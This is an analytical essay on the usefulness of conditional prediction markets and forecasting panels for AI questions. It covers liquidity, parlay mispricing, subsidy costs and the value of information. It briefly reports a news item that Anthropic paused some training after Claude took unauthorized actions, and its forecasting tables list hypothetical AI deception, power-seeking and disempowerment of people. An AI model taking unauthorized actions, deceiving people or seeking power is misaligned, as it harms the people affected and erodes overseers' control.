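The average forecasts for the two large groups were within four points of the results. The market's Brier score was 0.188, compared with about 0.249 for someone who knew the overall replication rate and forecast 54% every time. But a survey of forecasters before trading began scored 0.202, and its difference from the market could easily be due to chance. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll could be a cheaper way to choose experiments.

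The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the replication rate is 52% to 98% in the highest-priced group and 10% to 65% in the lowest-priced one, so the ranges overlap. The team calls the evidence for a difference "suggestive". Nobody repeated the other 15 experiments, so most of the market's mid-range forecasts remain untested.

The choice of resolution criteria matters here too. Another way to judge a replication is by whether the new effect is close enough in size to the original, given the uncertainty in both. By that standard, only 6 of the 12 highest-priced findings replicated, compared with 9 of the 12 lowest-priced. The traders were betting on statistical significance, so this isn't a fair test of them, and small, imprecise studies pass it more easily. But a reader who took the prices as a general measure of which findings to trust could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

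This was also a much easier setting for a conditional market than AI leadership. Repeating an experiment doesn't affect whether its finding is true, and the team used market prices to choose which experiments to repeat, so nothing like the late news in the coin market could bias the forecasts. The team could also guarantee every experiment a chance of being chosen, which nobody can do for an AI developer's chance of leading.

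### A contest for grants

Optimism, which develops a group of connected blockchain networks, tried using a market to award grants in 2025. It wanted to increase the value of the assets deposited with projects on its networks. Forecasters estimated how much this value would grow at each of 22 projects over 84 days if the project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's own currency. The five projects with the highest forecasts got the grants. The Grants Council, which normally makes these decisions, separately chose five projects from the same list.

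According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part using play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Of the 430, 89% had never taken part in Optimism's decisions before.

The market and the council agreed on two projects. The market's other three choices grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's other three. But one project, Balancer & Beets, accounted for most of that gap, and the council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's choices also included the worst performer of all the projects either side chose. With only three projects on each side, the council's choices could easily have done better than the market's.

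The forecasts were far too high. They added up to about $239 million of growth for the five winners, while a commenter on the post put the actual figure at about $31 million. Forecasters expected the most growth from Rocket Pool, at $59 million, but its deposits stayed at zero, apparently because of confusion about what the measure would count. Optimism suspects that people inflated their forecasts because they had no real money to lose, and that some wanted to help particular projects win grants.

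The commenter, who seems to have served on the council, objected to the comparison with it because members had received little more than a list of names. The commenter said random selection would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. The commenter also pointed out that some of the growth in dollars could have come from changes in currency and asset prices.

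Optimism then examined whether the grants had caused any growth by comparing projects just above and below the cut-off. The fifth- and sixth-placed projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth got a grant, so this comparison is a little like an experiment that assigns grants at random. The grants initially seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* accounted for how each project had been growing before the grants.

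The market may therefore have picked projects that were already growing, and this trial provides little evidence that it can find the projects where a grant makes a difference. With only five grants, though, Optimism could have missed a real effect.

### Predicting one man's taste in films

In March 2026, Kleros, which builds blockchain-based systems for settling disputes, opened markets on how its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that 113 people traded, many of them with $25 in free credit. They bet on the percentile score he would give each film if he watched it. A score of 70 would mean he liked the film more than 70% of the films he had rated.

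Lesaege watched five of the films: the three with the highest forecasts, one Kleros picked at random, and one he picked himself.

| Film | Why he watched it | Market forecast | His score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | High forecast | 71 | 27 |
| Alien | High forecast | 70 | 23 |
| Bacurau | High forecast | 67 | 30 |
| Judge Dredd | Random | 54 | 37 |
| Demolition Man | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

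The market's average error was 32 points. Kleros emphasises that this was lower than the errors of the film-rating site Criticker (38) and a version of ChatGPT without access to Lesaege's history (42). When ChatGPT could use his account's memory of his preferences, its error was 19.

But answering 50 for every film would have given an average error of only 22 points. The market's ranking was also the worst possible on the measure Kleros used, with the average film 2.4 places out of position, compared with 1.6 for a random order. The three films with the highest forecasts received the three lowest scores. Five films are too few to prove that the traders knew nothing about his taste, but the trial doesn't show that they could predict it.

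Some of the error came from how Kleros and Lesaege chose and scored the films. People are more likely to rate films they enjoyed, so Lesaege was comparing each new film with an unusually good set. Kleros thinks the scores would have been closer to the forecasts if Lesaege had compared each film with everything he had ever watched.

Choosing the films with the highest forecasts also makes overestimates more likely. If every forecast contains some random error, the highest ones will tend to be those with upward errors. The market's forecasts were 43 points too high on average for the top three films, but only 17 points too high for the randomly chosen one. Someone who compares accident forecasts for six possible AI leaders and focuses on the highest will face the same problem.

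Lesaege presumably expected to enjoy the film he chose himself, so his choice was evidence that he would give it a good score. A trader who understood this should have forecast higher scores for the less popular films, because Lesaege was unlikely to watch one unless Kleros picked it at random or he wanted to see it.

### The missing track records

The most obvious source of further evidence is Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran until the end of 2024. Metaculus planned to post one new conditional question a week, or about 60 in total. But nobody, including Metaculus, seems to have published an analysis of how accurate the forecasts were, for the tournament or for conditional pairs in general.

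Such an analysis would be useful, but it couldn't settle much by itself. Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, so 60 questions would produce at most 60 scores. If the forecasts averaged 50%, the share of "yes" results would often differ from that by six or seven percentage points by chance, so only a large bias would be detectable.

There doesn't seem to be a separate analysis of Manifold's conditional markets either. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares prices at three points in each market's life with the final result, but it leaves out cancelled markets, which include every conditional market whose condition failed. It combines the remaining conditional markets with ordinary ones.

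### What ordinary markets can tell us

Ordinary prediction markets have a much longer record, and their accuracy depends on the subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Prices in political markets were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract that cost 70 cents a week before it resolved had about an 83% chance of paying out. In the last two days before the answer was known, sports prices were close to calibrated and weather prices were too extreme.

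Le's categories don't include AI. On Polymarket, 42.5% of markets fell into an "other" group that mixed technology launches with celebrity news and jokes, so the study doesn't show how to correct a price on AI leadership. Many questions about AI take years to settle, so the most relevant pattern may be that prices in general were too close to 50% when the answer was more than a month away.

Some older evidence on AI forecasts comes from Metaculus, a platform without trading. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* discusses a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, which is slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The paper still describes the forecasts as useful.

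Markets can also do badly on subjects that attract few experts. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared Polymarket's prices with other forecasts of flu and measles in the United States. In 16 weekly flu markets, Polymarket did worse than most of the models that research groups had submitted to a government forecasting project, and worse than the project's combined forecast on every measure. The best mixture of the market and the combined forecast gave the market no weight on two of the three measures used.

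For measles, a simple statistical model that used only past case numbers beat the market every month, even though traders could have looked up the same numbers and added anything else they knew. Traders also made some basic mistakes. In the first flu market, prices implied a nearly 8% chance that the total would be below the number of cases already recorded, which was impossible because a running total can't fall.

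Dudley and Magdaleno covered one platform and a short period, but their comparison gave the market an advantage because it included prices from after the other forecasters had submitted their numbers. They think low trading volume and a lack of expertise explain much of the result. A typical flu market had $15,000 to $25,000 of trading, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 presidential election. A market on AI accidents might have the same weaknesses, and it wouldn't have weekly data to correct its prices.

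### Why a good record may not carry over

Conditional forecasts about AI could be wrong even if ordinary AI markets were perfectly calibrated. Suppose developers A and B each have a 50% chance of leading, and the overall chance of an accident is 20%. These figures are consistent with a 10% chance of an accident if A leads and 30% if B leads, but equally with the reverse. Traders can have an excellent record of predicting who leads and how often accidents happen without knowing how the two are related, which is the one thing a conditional forecast adds.

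Small biases in ordinary prices can also produce a large one in a conditional forecast. If a developer has a 40% chance of leading and a 12% chance of leading and then having an accident, the correct conditional probability of an accident is 30%. Le found that prices of Kalshi contracts more than a month from settlement were, on average, too close to 50%. A bias of that size would move the two prices to about 42 and 18 cents, and dividing 18 by 42 gives a conditional probability of 43% instead of 30%.

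There is little evidence about how large the bias would be for a less likely leader. Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and if a developer has a 3% chance of leading, a joint contract on that developer leading and an accident following can't be worth more than 3 cents.

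## Is there enough money in AI markets for their conditional prices to be informative?

AI markets probably don't have enough money yet for their conditional prices to be informative. Traders have bet millions of dollars on which company will have the best AI model, but much less on what developers and governments will do next. A conditional price also requires a contract that links the two, and no such contract on AI seems to have attracted much money.

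### How much people bet

Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, shows $6 million of trading by over 12,000 people in a contract on Google having the best model at the end of 2025. For a contract on an unlikely winner two months earlier, it shows only $59,000 of trading by 135 people.

The totals for questions about other events at AI developers are mostly closer to the second figure. In February 2026, for example, the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safety restrictions on the use of its models. Polymarket's users then bet on whether the two would reach a deal. The table also includes a question about government restrictions, from Orrery's *The market moved*, and one about Anthropic's share offering, from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* Some of these contracts were still open when the totals were recorded,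 so the totals may have grown since.

| Question | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Will Google have the best model at the end of 2025? | $6 million | 12,396 |
| Will Anthropic have the best model at the end of June 2026? | $1.96 million | Not given |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? (all answers) | $319,000 | Not given |
| Will Anthropic and the Pentagon make a deal by 30 April 2026? | $102,000 | 593 |
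| Will they make a deal by 30 June 2026? | $28,000 | 246 |
| Will the US government remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026? | $10,400 | Not given |

Most of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket goes to sports, crypto prices and elections. Polymarket's users traded $3.7 billion on the 2024 US presidential election, over 600 times the volume of the Google contract.

Volume also exaggerates how much information a market has gathered. The last trades that Struct lists for the Google contract were at 99.9 cents, and one person sold about $7,600 worth at that price. Trades like these add to volume but happen when the answer is already almost certain.

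Even the best-funded AI markets help with only one part of a conditional forecast, the probability of the condition. In June 2026, trading on which company would have the best model at the end of the month reached $16 million across all companies, according to Blockchain News' *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%*. None of those bets were on what would happen if Anthropic led.

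### What it takes to move a price

Liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much, is a better guide than volume. Orrery's *Will Anthropic have the third best AI model* covers a contract for the end of April 2026, for which visible offers to buy and sell totaled only $3,100. Orrery warned that small orders could move the price and advised readers to treat it as a soft estimate. A more prominent contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the same month had $10,900 of liquidity. Orrery's *Will Anthropic have the #1 AI model* shows that contract's price falling from 90 to 83 cents in four hours.

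Another useful measure is the spread, the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell. In November 2026, Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion when it went public. A "Yes" contract cost 11.1 cents and a "No" contract cost 96.8 cents. Buying "No" at 96.8 cents is equivalent to selling "Yes" at 3.2 cents, so the spread was 7.9 cents. The displayed 7% was the midpoint between the two "Yes" prices, and a trader who thought the true chance was 4% or 10% had no reason to accept either offer.

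### A 40% chance of what?

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on social media that Anthropic had a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure and told investors it was too high to ignore, because prediction markets combine the bets of people with real money at risk. It didn't report how much money was at risk or what counted as a pause.

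The definition matters because Anthropic had already temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Given this, 40% might be too low for a brief pause in one kind of training, but it would be extraordinarily high for a halt to all training. 24/7 Wall St. interpreted the figure as referring to a full halt when it warned of damage to chip suppliers.

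Nobody seems to have reported the volume behind the price. If the contract had as little liquidity as the one on the third-best model, one person with a few thousand dollars could have changed the headline. Nobody seems to have reported how the contract resolved either, but the result wouldn't tell us much about the forecast, because either outcome is common for an event with a 40% chance.

An investor would also need to forecast what would happen to chip orders if Anthropic paused, and the 40% figure doesn't help with that.

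### Dividing one uncertain price by another

When a conditional forecast is calculated from a joint contract, errors in two prices affect it. Suppose a contract on a developer leading costs 30 cents, and a joint contract on that developer leading and a major accident following costs 6 cents. The implied chance of an accident if that developer leads is 6/30, or 20%. But if the first price could be wrong by 2 cents and the second by 3 cents, the implied chance could be as low as 3/32, or about 9%, or as high as 9/28, or about 32%.

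The range is even wider for an unlikely condition, such as a merger between two developers:

| Condition | Price of the condition | Price of the joint contract | Implied probability | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer leads | 30 cents, give or take 2 | 6 cents, give or take 3 | 20% | 9% to 32% |
| The merger happens | 3 cents, give or take 1 | 1 cent, give or take half a cent | 33% | 12.5% to 75% |

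These ranges are worst cases because they assume that the two errors are as large as possible and in opposite directions. But most of the uncertainty in the first row comes from the joint contract. Even if the price of the contract on the developer leading were exactly right, the range would still be 10% to 30%.

For the conditional forecast to be within 5 percentage points of the truth, the joint price has to be accurate to within 1.5 cents if the developer has a 30% chance of leading, and to within 0.15 cents if the merger has a 3% chance of happening.

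It is reasonable to assume an error of 3 cents, because in a market with a spread of 7.9 cents, like the one on Anthropic's value, the midpoint could be wrong by almost 4 cents in either direction. If the forecasts for two possible leaders were each uncertain by 10 points, a reader couldn't tell whether a nine-point gap between them, as in the earlier example with A and B, was real.

A called-off contract avoids the division because its price is already the conditional probability, so a 3-cent error in the price is only a 3-point error in the probability. But traders have little reason to correct that price when the condition is unlikely, for the reasons given in the section on refunds.

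### Prices that cannot be right

The closest thing to a large market in joint contracts is Kalshi's "combos", known to gamblers as parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. A customer asks for a price on a combination, and professional traders called market makers reply with quotes. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) compared 549 combos with 999 ordinary Kalshi contracts of similar size. The average spread was 11.9 cents for combos and 5.1 cents for ordinary contracts.

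Each combo had 4.5 quotes on average, but taking the best "Yes" price from one market maker and the best "No" price from another narrowed the spread by only 0.2 cents. Combos of just two events had much wider spreads, of 24 to 26 cents. A joint contract on a developer leading and an accident following would also combine two events. If it were worth 6 cents and had even half that spread, a market maker might sell it for 12 cents and pay nothing for it, so the conditional forecast could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

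Rana and colleagues also asked for prices on 33 pairs of events, each combining a basketball result with a tennis result. The two results should be almost unrelated, so the fair price is roughly one probability multiplied by the other. All 33 quotes were higher than that. Thirteen were higher than the price of the less likely event alone, even though two events can't both happen more often than one of them does. In the worst case, the two events cost 82 and 14 cents, so the fair price of the pair was about 11.5 cents, but the quote was 80 cents.

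The quotes were offers to sell, and an offer can be absurdly high if nobody has to accept it, so they don't show that anyone believed there was an 80% chance. But a website that displayed the latest quote as a probability would badly mislead its readers, and a conditional forecast calculated from that quote would put the probability of one event given the other at 80/82, or 98%.

Basketball fans keep buying in this market despite its prices. Kalshi's customers bought 5,436 combos on six basketball games on 7 March 2026, and Rana and colleagues calculate that the sellers made about $244,000. That sum equals three-quarters of all the money traded on Anthropic's value by November. Market makers therefore have good reason to hire staff and build models for basketball, but very little reason to do so for AI accidents.

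*ParlayMarket* proposes an automated market maker that would be much cheaper to run than a separate one for every combination of events. It stores one number for each event and one for each pair of events, so 20 events need 210 numbers instead of over a million. When someone trades one contract, the market maker updates the prices of all related contracts. Its expected loss grows at most with the square of the number of events, rather than doubling with each new event.

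The system has to use bets on combinations of events to learn how the events are related, though. In simulations where traders bet only on single events, it lost more money than simpler systems, including one that priced every contract separately. AI markets resemble those simulations because they have plenty of bets on who leads and almost none on leadership combined with another event. The system also can't represent an accident that becomes likely only when three things happen together, and it needs an extra step to handle events that exclude one another, such as each of six companies finishing first.

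### What arbitrage can and cannot correct

Traders can profit from prices that contradict each other, which is called arbitrage. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million this way on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Some of the contradictions were within a single market, for instance when "Yes" contracts on every possible winner cost less than $1 in total.

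Other opportunities involved two related markets. The questions about a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrate this. Any deal by 30 April is also a deal by 30 June, so "Yes" for June should never cost less than "Yes" for April. If "Yes" costs 20 cents for April and 15 cents for June, a trader can buy "No" for April at 80 cents and "Yes" for June at 15 cents. She pays 95 cents in total and receives at least $1 whatever happens.

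The $40 million shows that people look for these mistakes, but also that Polymarket's prices were often inconsistent. Related markets are hard to find because the number of possible comparisons grows rapidly as markets are added, so Saguillo and colleagues used language models to identify questions that depended on each other. The profit isn't guaranteed either, since a trader may complete the first purchase and find that someone else has already taken the second.

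Arbitrage also leaves a lot of room for error in conditional forecasts. If market prices imply a 30% chance that a developer leads and a 20% chance of an accident, a contract that pays $1 if both happen can cost anything from 0 to 20 cents without contradicting either price, so the implied chance of an accident if the developer leads could be anything from 0% to 67%. Only traders who know something about how the two events are related can narrow that range.

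### Waiting until 2030 to be paid

Many of the outcomes that matter would take years to settle. Traders give up the interest they could earn elsewhere while they wait, so they leave some pricing errors uncorrected.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains why the delay affects cheap and expensive contracts differently. Suppose an event has a 20% chance. If "Yes" costs 18 cents, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If "Yes" costs 22 cents, someone who buys "No" at 78 cents also expects to gain 2 cents, but her return is only 2.6%. More people will therefore correct a price that is too low than one that is too high, so low prices tend to drift upwards. Maresca credits this explanation to the economist Antweiler. It may account for part of the bias towards 50% that Le found in long-running markets.

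Joint contracts are usually cheap, so the effect on them can be large. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of leading at the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 10% chance of a major accident by the end of 2030. The joint contract is worth 3 cents. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and who gets no interest on her bet, will pay at most 2.6 cents for "Yes" in December 2026. She will pay at most 83 cents for "No", so she won't buy it until "Yes" costs more than 17 cents. Between those prices, she won't trade. The implied chance of an accident if the developer leads could therefore be anywhere between 9% and 57%, even if every trader knew that it was 10%.

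Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for some markets. Too few long-running markets have resolved since then to measure the effect of interest, so Maresca simulated it. He used language models as traders, half with a high risk tolerance and half with a medium one. He varied whether the market would settle in four days or two years, and whether it paid interest. He gave the models the same information in each case, and he knew the true probabilities.

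Without interest, traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day market but only 17% into the two-year one. Paying interest raised the two-year share to 62% and recovered about 83% of the lost accuracy. Even without interest, the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in an earlier study of real trades on the exchange Intrade.

Those estimates could differ because the older study attributed errors to the delay when they had other causes, such as a lack of information about distant events. They could also differ because language models are more rational than human traders, which Maresca acknowledges as a limitation. Even a bias of 0.72 points would matter if the condition were unlikely. In the price of a joint contract, it would shift the conditional forecast by 2.4 points if the condition had a 30% chance and by 24 points if it had a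 3% chance.

The interest only partly compensates traders for tying up their money. The platforms pay it on a bet's current value, so a trader who spends $500 on contracts earns interest on only $250 if the contracts' price halves. A trader who would otherwise have bought stocks gives up more than 4% a year.

### What a subsidy would cost

A sponsor who wants a conditional forecast could pay for the liquidity herself. The usual method is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the formula behind the automated market makers described earlier. The program keeps track of how many contracts it has sold on each of n possible outcomes, written q₁ to qₙ, and calculates

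C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of an outcome is its term in the brackets divided by the sum of all the terms, so the prices always add up to $1. When the sponsor chooses a larger b, each purchase moves the price less.

The formula also limits the sponsor's loss. Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b × ln n. By the end, traders have paid a total equal to the final value of C minus b × ln n. If outcome 1 happens, the sponsor owes them q₁ dollars. C can never be lower than q₁, because the first term alone would make it equal to q₁ and the other terms only add to it, so she can lose at most b × ln n.

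Suppose she wants to know how likely an accident is if each of five named developers, or "any other company", leads. Each of these six possibilities can occur with or without an accident, so there are 12 outcomes and her maximum loss is 2.48 times b. Suppose also that, once traders have moved prices to realistic levels, one developer has a 30% chance of leading and the joint contract on that developer leading and an accident happening costs 6 cents. A trader who knows that the joint contract should cost 9 cents can buy it until it does, which raises the implied chance of an accident if that developer leads from 20% to 28%.

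| b | Sponsor's maximum loss | Cost of moving the joint price from 6 to 9 cents | Expected profit if 9 cents is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,500 | $32 | $7 |
| $100,000 | $250,000 | $3,200 | $700 |
| $1 million | $2.5 million | $32,000 | $7,000 |

With the smallest subsidy, anyone could distort the forecast by spending the price of a meal, and nobody would do serious research to correct it. An expert who spent a week or two on the question might earn a reasonable fee with the largest subsidy. But if the developer had only a 3% chance of leading, the profit from correcting a similar error would be about $650 even with that subsidy.

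The sponsor should expect to lose most of the maximum if trading stays open until everyone knows the answer. Traders who read the news first will buy the winning outcome until it costs nearly $1, and they will profit at her expense. She can save money by closing the market earlier. She also has to set aside $250,000 until 2030. At 4% a year, she loses about $42,000 in interest over those four years.

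$2.5 million is a lot for one set of forecasts, but little for a large AI developer or a government. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh argue in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that AI developers, big technology companies and philanthropists should fund markets on questions such as how many people will work in a given occupation in one, two or five years. They favour sponsorship, which Polymarket already allows, in which the funder pays people who post offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. They hope a sponsored market will attract enough traders to survive without further payments, but say nobody knows how much money that would take.

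Fradkin and colleagues' proposal is strongest on the choice of outcomes. They want contracts that anyone can verify, that rely on statistics which will still exist when the contract resolves, that no trader can manipulate, and that people care about. US employment figures pass the first three tests. Contracts on unemployment have so far failed the fourth because too few people trade them, but Fradkin and colleagues think this can be fixed. Contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure fail the second test, which rules out many questions about accidents inside AI developers.

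None of their suggested contracts is conditional, although a sponsor could add a condition. "If Anthropic has the best model at the end of 2027, how many bookkeepers will the US have in 2029?" has a reliable outcome that Anthropic employees couldn't do much to change. But the sponsor would have to pay for forecasts for every possible leader, and those forecasts might be almost the same.

A commenter on the proposal warns that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a narrow spread and a price that looks reliable without adding new information. The risk is greater if the sponsors also do most of the trading. Payments for narrow spreads reward people for posting offers, whether or not the price is right. The payments improve the forecast only if better-informed traders trade against those offers, and there may not be many such traders for questions about AI accidents.

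### Traders who work at AI developers

The best-informed traders often work for the companies concerned. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on events such as model releases. In 2026, US authorities charged a Google employee over prediction-market bets that allegedly relied on such information.

Hanson and some other economists have argued that insiders make prices more accurate, which is the purpose of a prediction market. An employee who knows that a model has failed its safety tests can move the price weeks before the company announces a delay. Trading by insiders would also reduce the bias in decision markets that arises when developers know things that traders don't.

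But insiders take their profits from other traders, who may respond by leaving. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, and one in ten orders comes from an insider who already knows the answer. The other orders are random. A market maker who buys and sells at 50 cents will lose money to the insider. To break even, she has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45, a spread of 10 cents. In a market that already has few traders, she may not offer a price at all.

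Insiders may also withhold useful information until they have finished trading on it, and some could delay a release to win a bet. In the US, trading event contracts on an employer's confidential information can be illegal. An insider who can't legally bet may still be able to tell a regulator or a journalist what she knows, and the public would then learn the reason as well as the probability.

Insiders would probably improve conditional forecasts about AI less than either side of this argument assumes. An engineer may know next week's release date and how her company's newest model did in testing, but she doesn't know who will lead at the end of 2027, and no one has inside information about an accident in 2029. Her trades would make short-term prices on which developer leads more accurate, but they wouldn't reveal much about what follows.

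### Contracts that regulators may block

US law restricts bets on some of the most important outcomes. Since 2010, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates exchanges such as Kalshi, has been able to block contracts that involve crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. One reason is that someone who bets on an attack has a motive to carry it out.

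In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Kalshi could offer contracts on elections. She reasoned that the law concerns the event people are betting on, and an election is neither a crime nor a game. The same reasoning should allow contracts on which developer leads, whether two developers merge, or whether Congress passes an AI law. It might also allow contracts on an accident caused by a faulty model, since the law doesn't list accidents.

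But many of the worst outcomes would involve a crime. The commission could block a contract that covered terrorists using an AI model to make a biological weapon, or criminals using one to shut down a power grid. A contract on Abaluck's example, an AI-assisted incident that kills a million people, would be hard to list for this reason. An exchange could exclude deliberate attacks from the definition, but its prices would then understate the total risk. They might also make the wrong developer look safer if one company's models were prone to accidents and another's were easier to misuse.

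Polymarket directs US customers to a separate site, so American rules don't cover all of its business in the same way. Political pressure can also stop a legal market. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East after senators objected that people could profit from terrorism. Platforms that score forecasts without paying bettors can ask about such events much more freely.

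## What have panels of experts and skilled forecasters contributed?

A panel can forecast what follows from a condition that nobody would bet on, because its organisers pay people to give estimates and don't need a buyer and a seller for each condition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has collected several sets of conditional forecasts about AI this way. These forecasts mostly concern how fast AI improves and which incidents happen, rather than which developer leads.

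### Asking without a market

A forecaster typically estimates how likely the outcome is, how likely the condition is, and how likely the outcome would be if the condition occurred. Suppose she gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, a warning shot a 20% chance, and a catastrophe after a warning shot a 30% chance. The chance of both happening is then 30% of 20%, or 6%. The other 4 percentage points of the 10% must come from the 80% of cases without a warning shot, so the chance of a catastrophe in those cases is 5%.

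If she had given the warning shot a 40% chance, her answers would imply a 12% chance of both events, which is impossible when the catastrophe has only a 10% chance overall. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) programmed their survey to catch this error and prompt forecasters to revise their answers. They report that forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent answers.

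Panels are also fairly cheap. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60. Nearly 600 people completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average, but most were members of the public who received a small flat fee, so the payments probably came to around $150,000. By comparison, the market subsidy in the previous section that made research moderately worthwhile could cost $2.5 million. Panellists also earned as much for thinking about unlikely scenarios as likely ones, but their pay didn't depend on accuracy, since the only prizes were for written reasoning.

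### Which conditions are worth asking about?

McCaslin and colleagues looked for the events that would be most informative to forecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimates. The team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set.

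The team ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. If an answer moves a forecast from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The value of information weights the changes after a "yes" and a "no" by how likely each answer is. With U for the outcome and c for the condition, it is

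P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

In the earlier example, a warning shot raises the forecast from 10% to 30%, which counts as a change of 0.154. The absence of one lowers it from 10% to 5%, a change of 0.017. A warning shot has a 20% chance of happening, so the value of information is 20% × 0.154 + 80% × 0.017, or 0.044. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be the most valuable information for the forecaster, with a value of 0.325. By comparison, the answer to the warning-shot question is expected to remove about 14% of her uncertainty. If a warning shot had only a 1% chance but would still move her to 30%, the answer would be expected to remove about 0.5%.

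The same calculation applies to leadership. In the first section's table, the chance of the outcome was 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on which of three developers led. Learning who leads would resolve only 4.6% of the uncertainty about the outcome, even though the outcome was three times as likely under the riskiest leader as under the safest.

By this standard, the best questions in *Conditional Trees* did quite well. These are the superforecasters' average answers for five of them:

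| Condition | Chance | Extinction risk if it happens, compared with overall | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't help, by 2050 | 6% | 23 times | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel or their money, by 2030 | 16% | 13 times | 3.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 times | 1.6% |
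| A leading developer's AI deceives people, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 times | 1.0% |
| An AI arms race with no dominant country or company, by 2030 | 39% | 1.0 times | 0.3% |

The question in the last row is the closest to one about leadership, and the superforecasters thought they would learn almost nothing from its answer. But it combined a race between the US and China with one between companies, and it compared companies by share price. A developer's lead in AI might matter more to their forecasts.

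Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). But the platforms' questions weren't written for this purpose, and some were about subjects like chess and films. The team also chose most of its own questions because they had scored well in the quick first round, whereas it chose the platforms' questions for their popularity.

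One superforecaster had a large influence on the result. They gave the second condition in the table a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25%, and the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Without that superforecaster's answer, the interview questions would be roughly six times as informative rather than nine.

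The forecasts were also unstable. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two superforecasters raised their overall estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They had expected most of the conditions they rated to change their estimates by less than that.

### Does a warning shot raise the risk or lower it?

The second condition in the table, which McCaslin and colleagues call "administrative disempowerment", was also the top 2030 question among 11 experts who were worried about AI. Any one of five events would satisfy it. For example, AI systems could stop at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for a year. The experts gave the condition a 37% chance. On average, they would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.9 if it happened,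 which would raise their average estimate from 17% to about 32%.

The expert who suggested this condition had in mind an incident followed by an inadequate response. The final wording leaves out the response, so forecasters had to guess how governments would react. The first condition in the table includes the inadequate response, which partly explains why that condition looks so alarming. The same million deaths might lower the risk of extinction if strict and effective rules followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some members of LEAP, the institute's recurring expert panel, similarly expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

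A warning shot can be bad news about how dangerous AI is and good news about how people will respond. Forecasters who already expect dangerous AI learn little about the danger, so the news about the response may matter more to them. Sceptics may learn more about the danger. A question about "a warning shot" alone averages the two effects, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is good or bad news overall.

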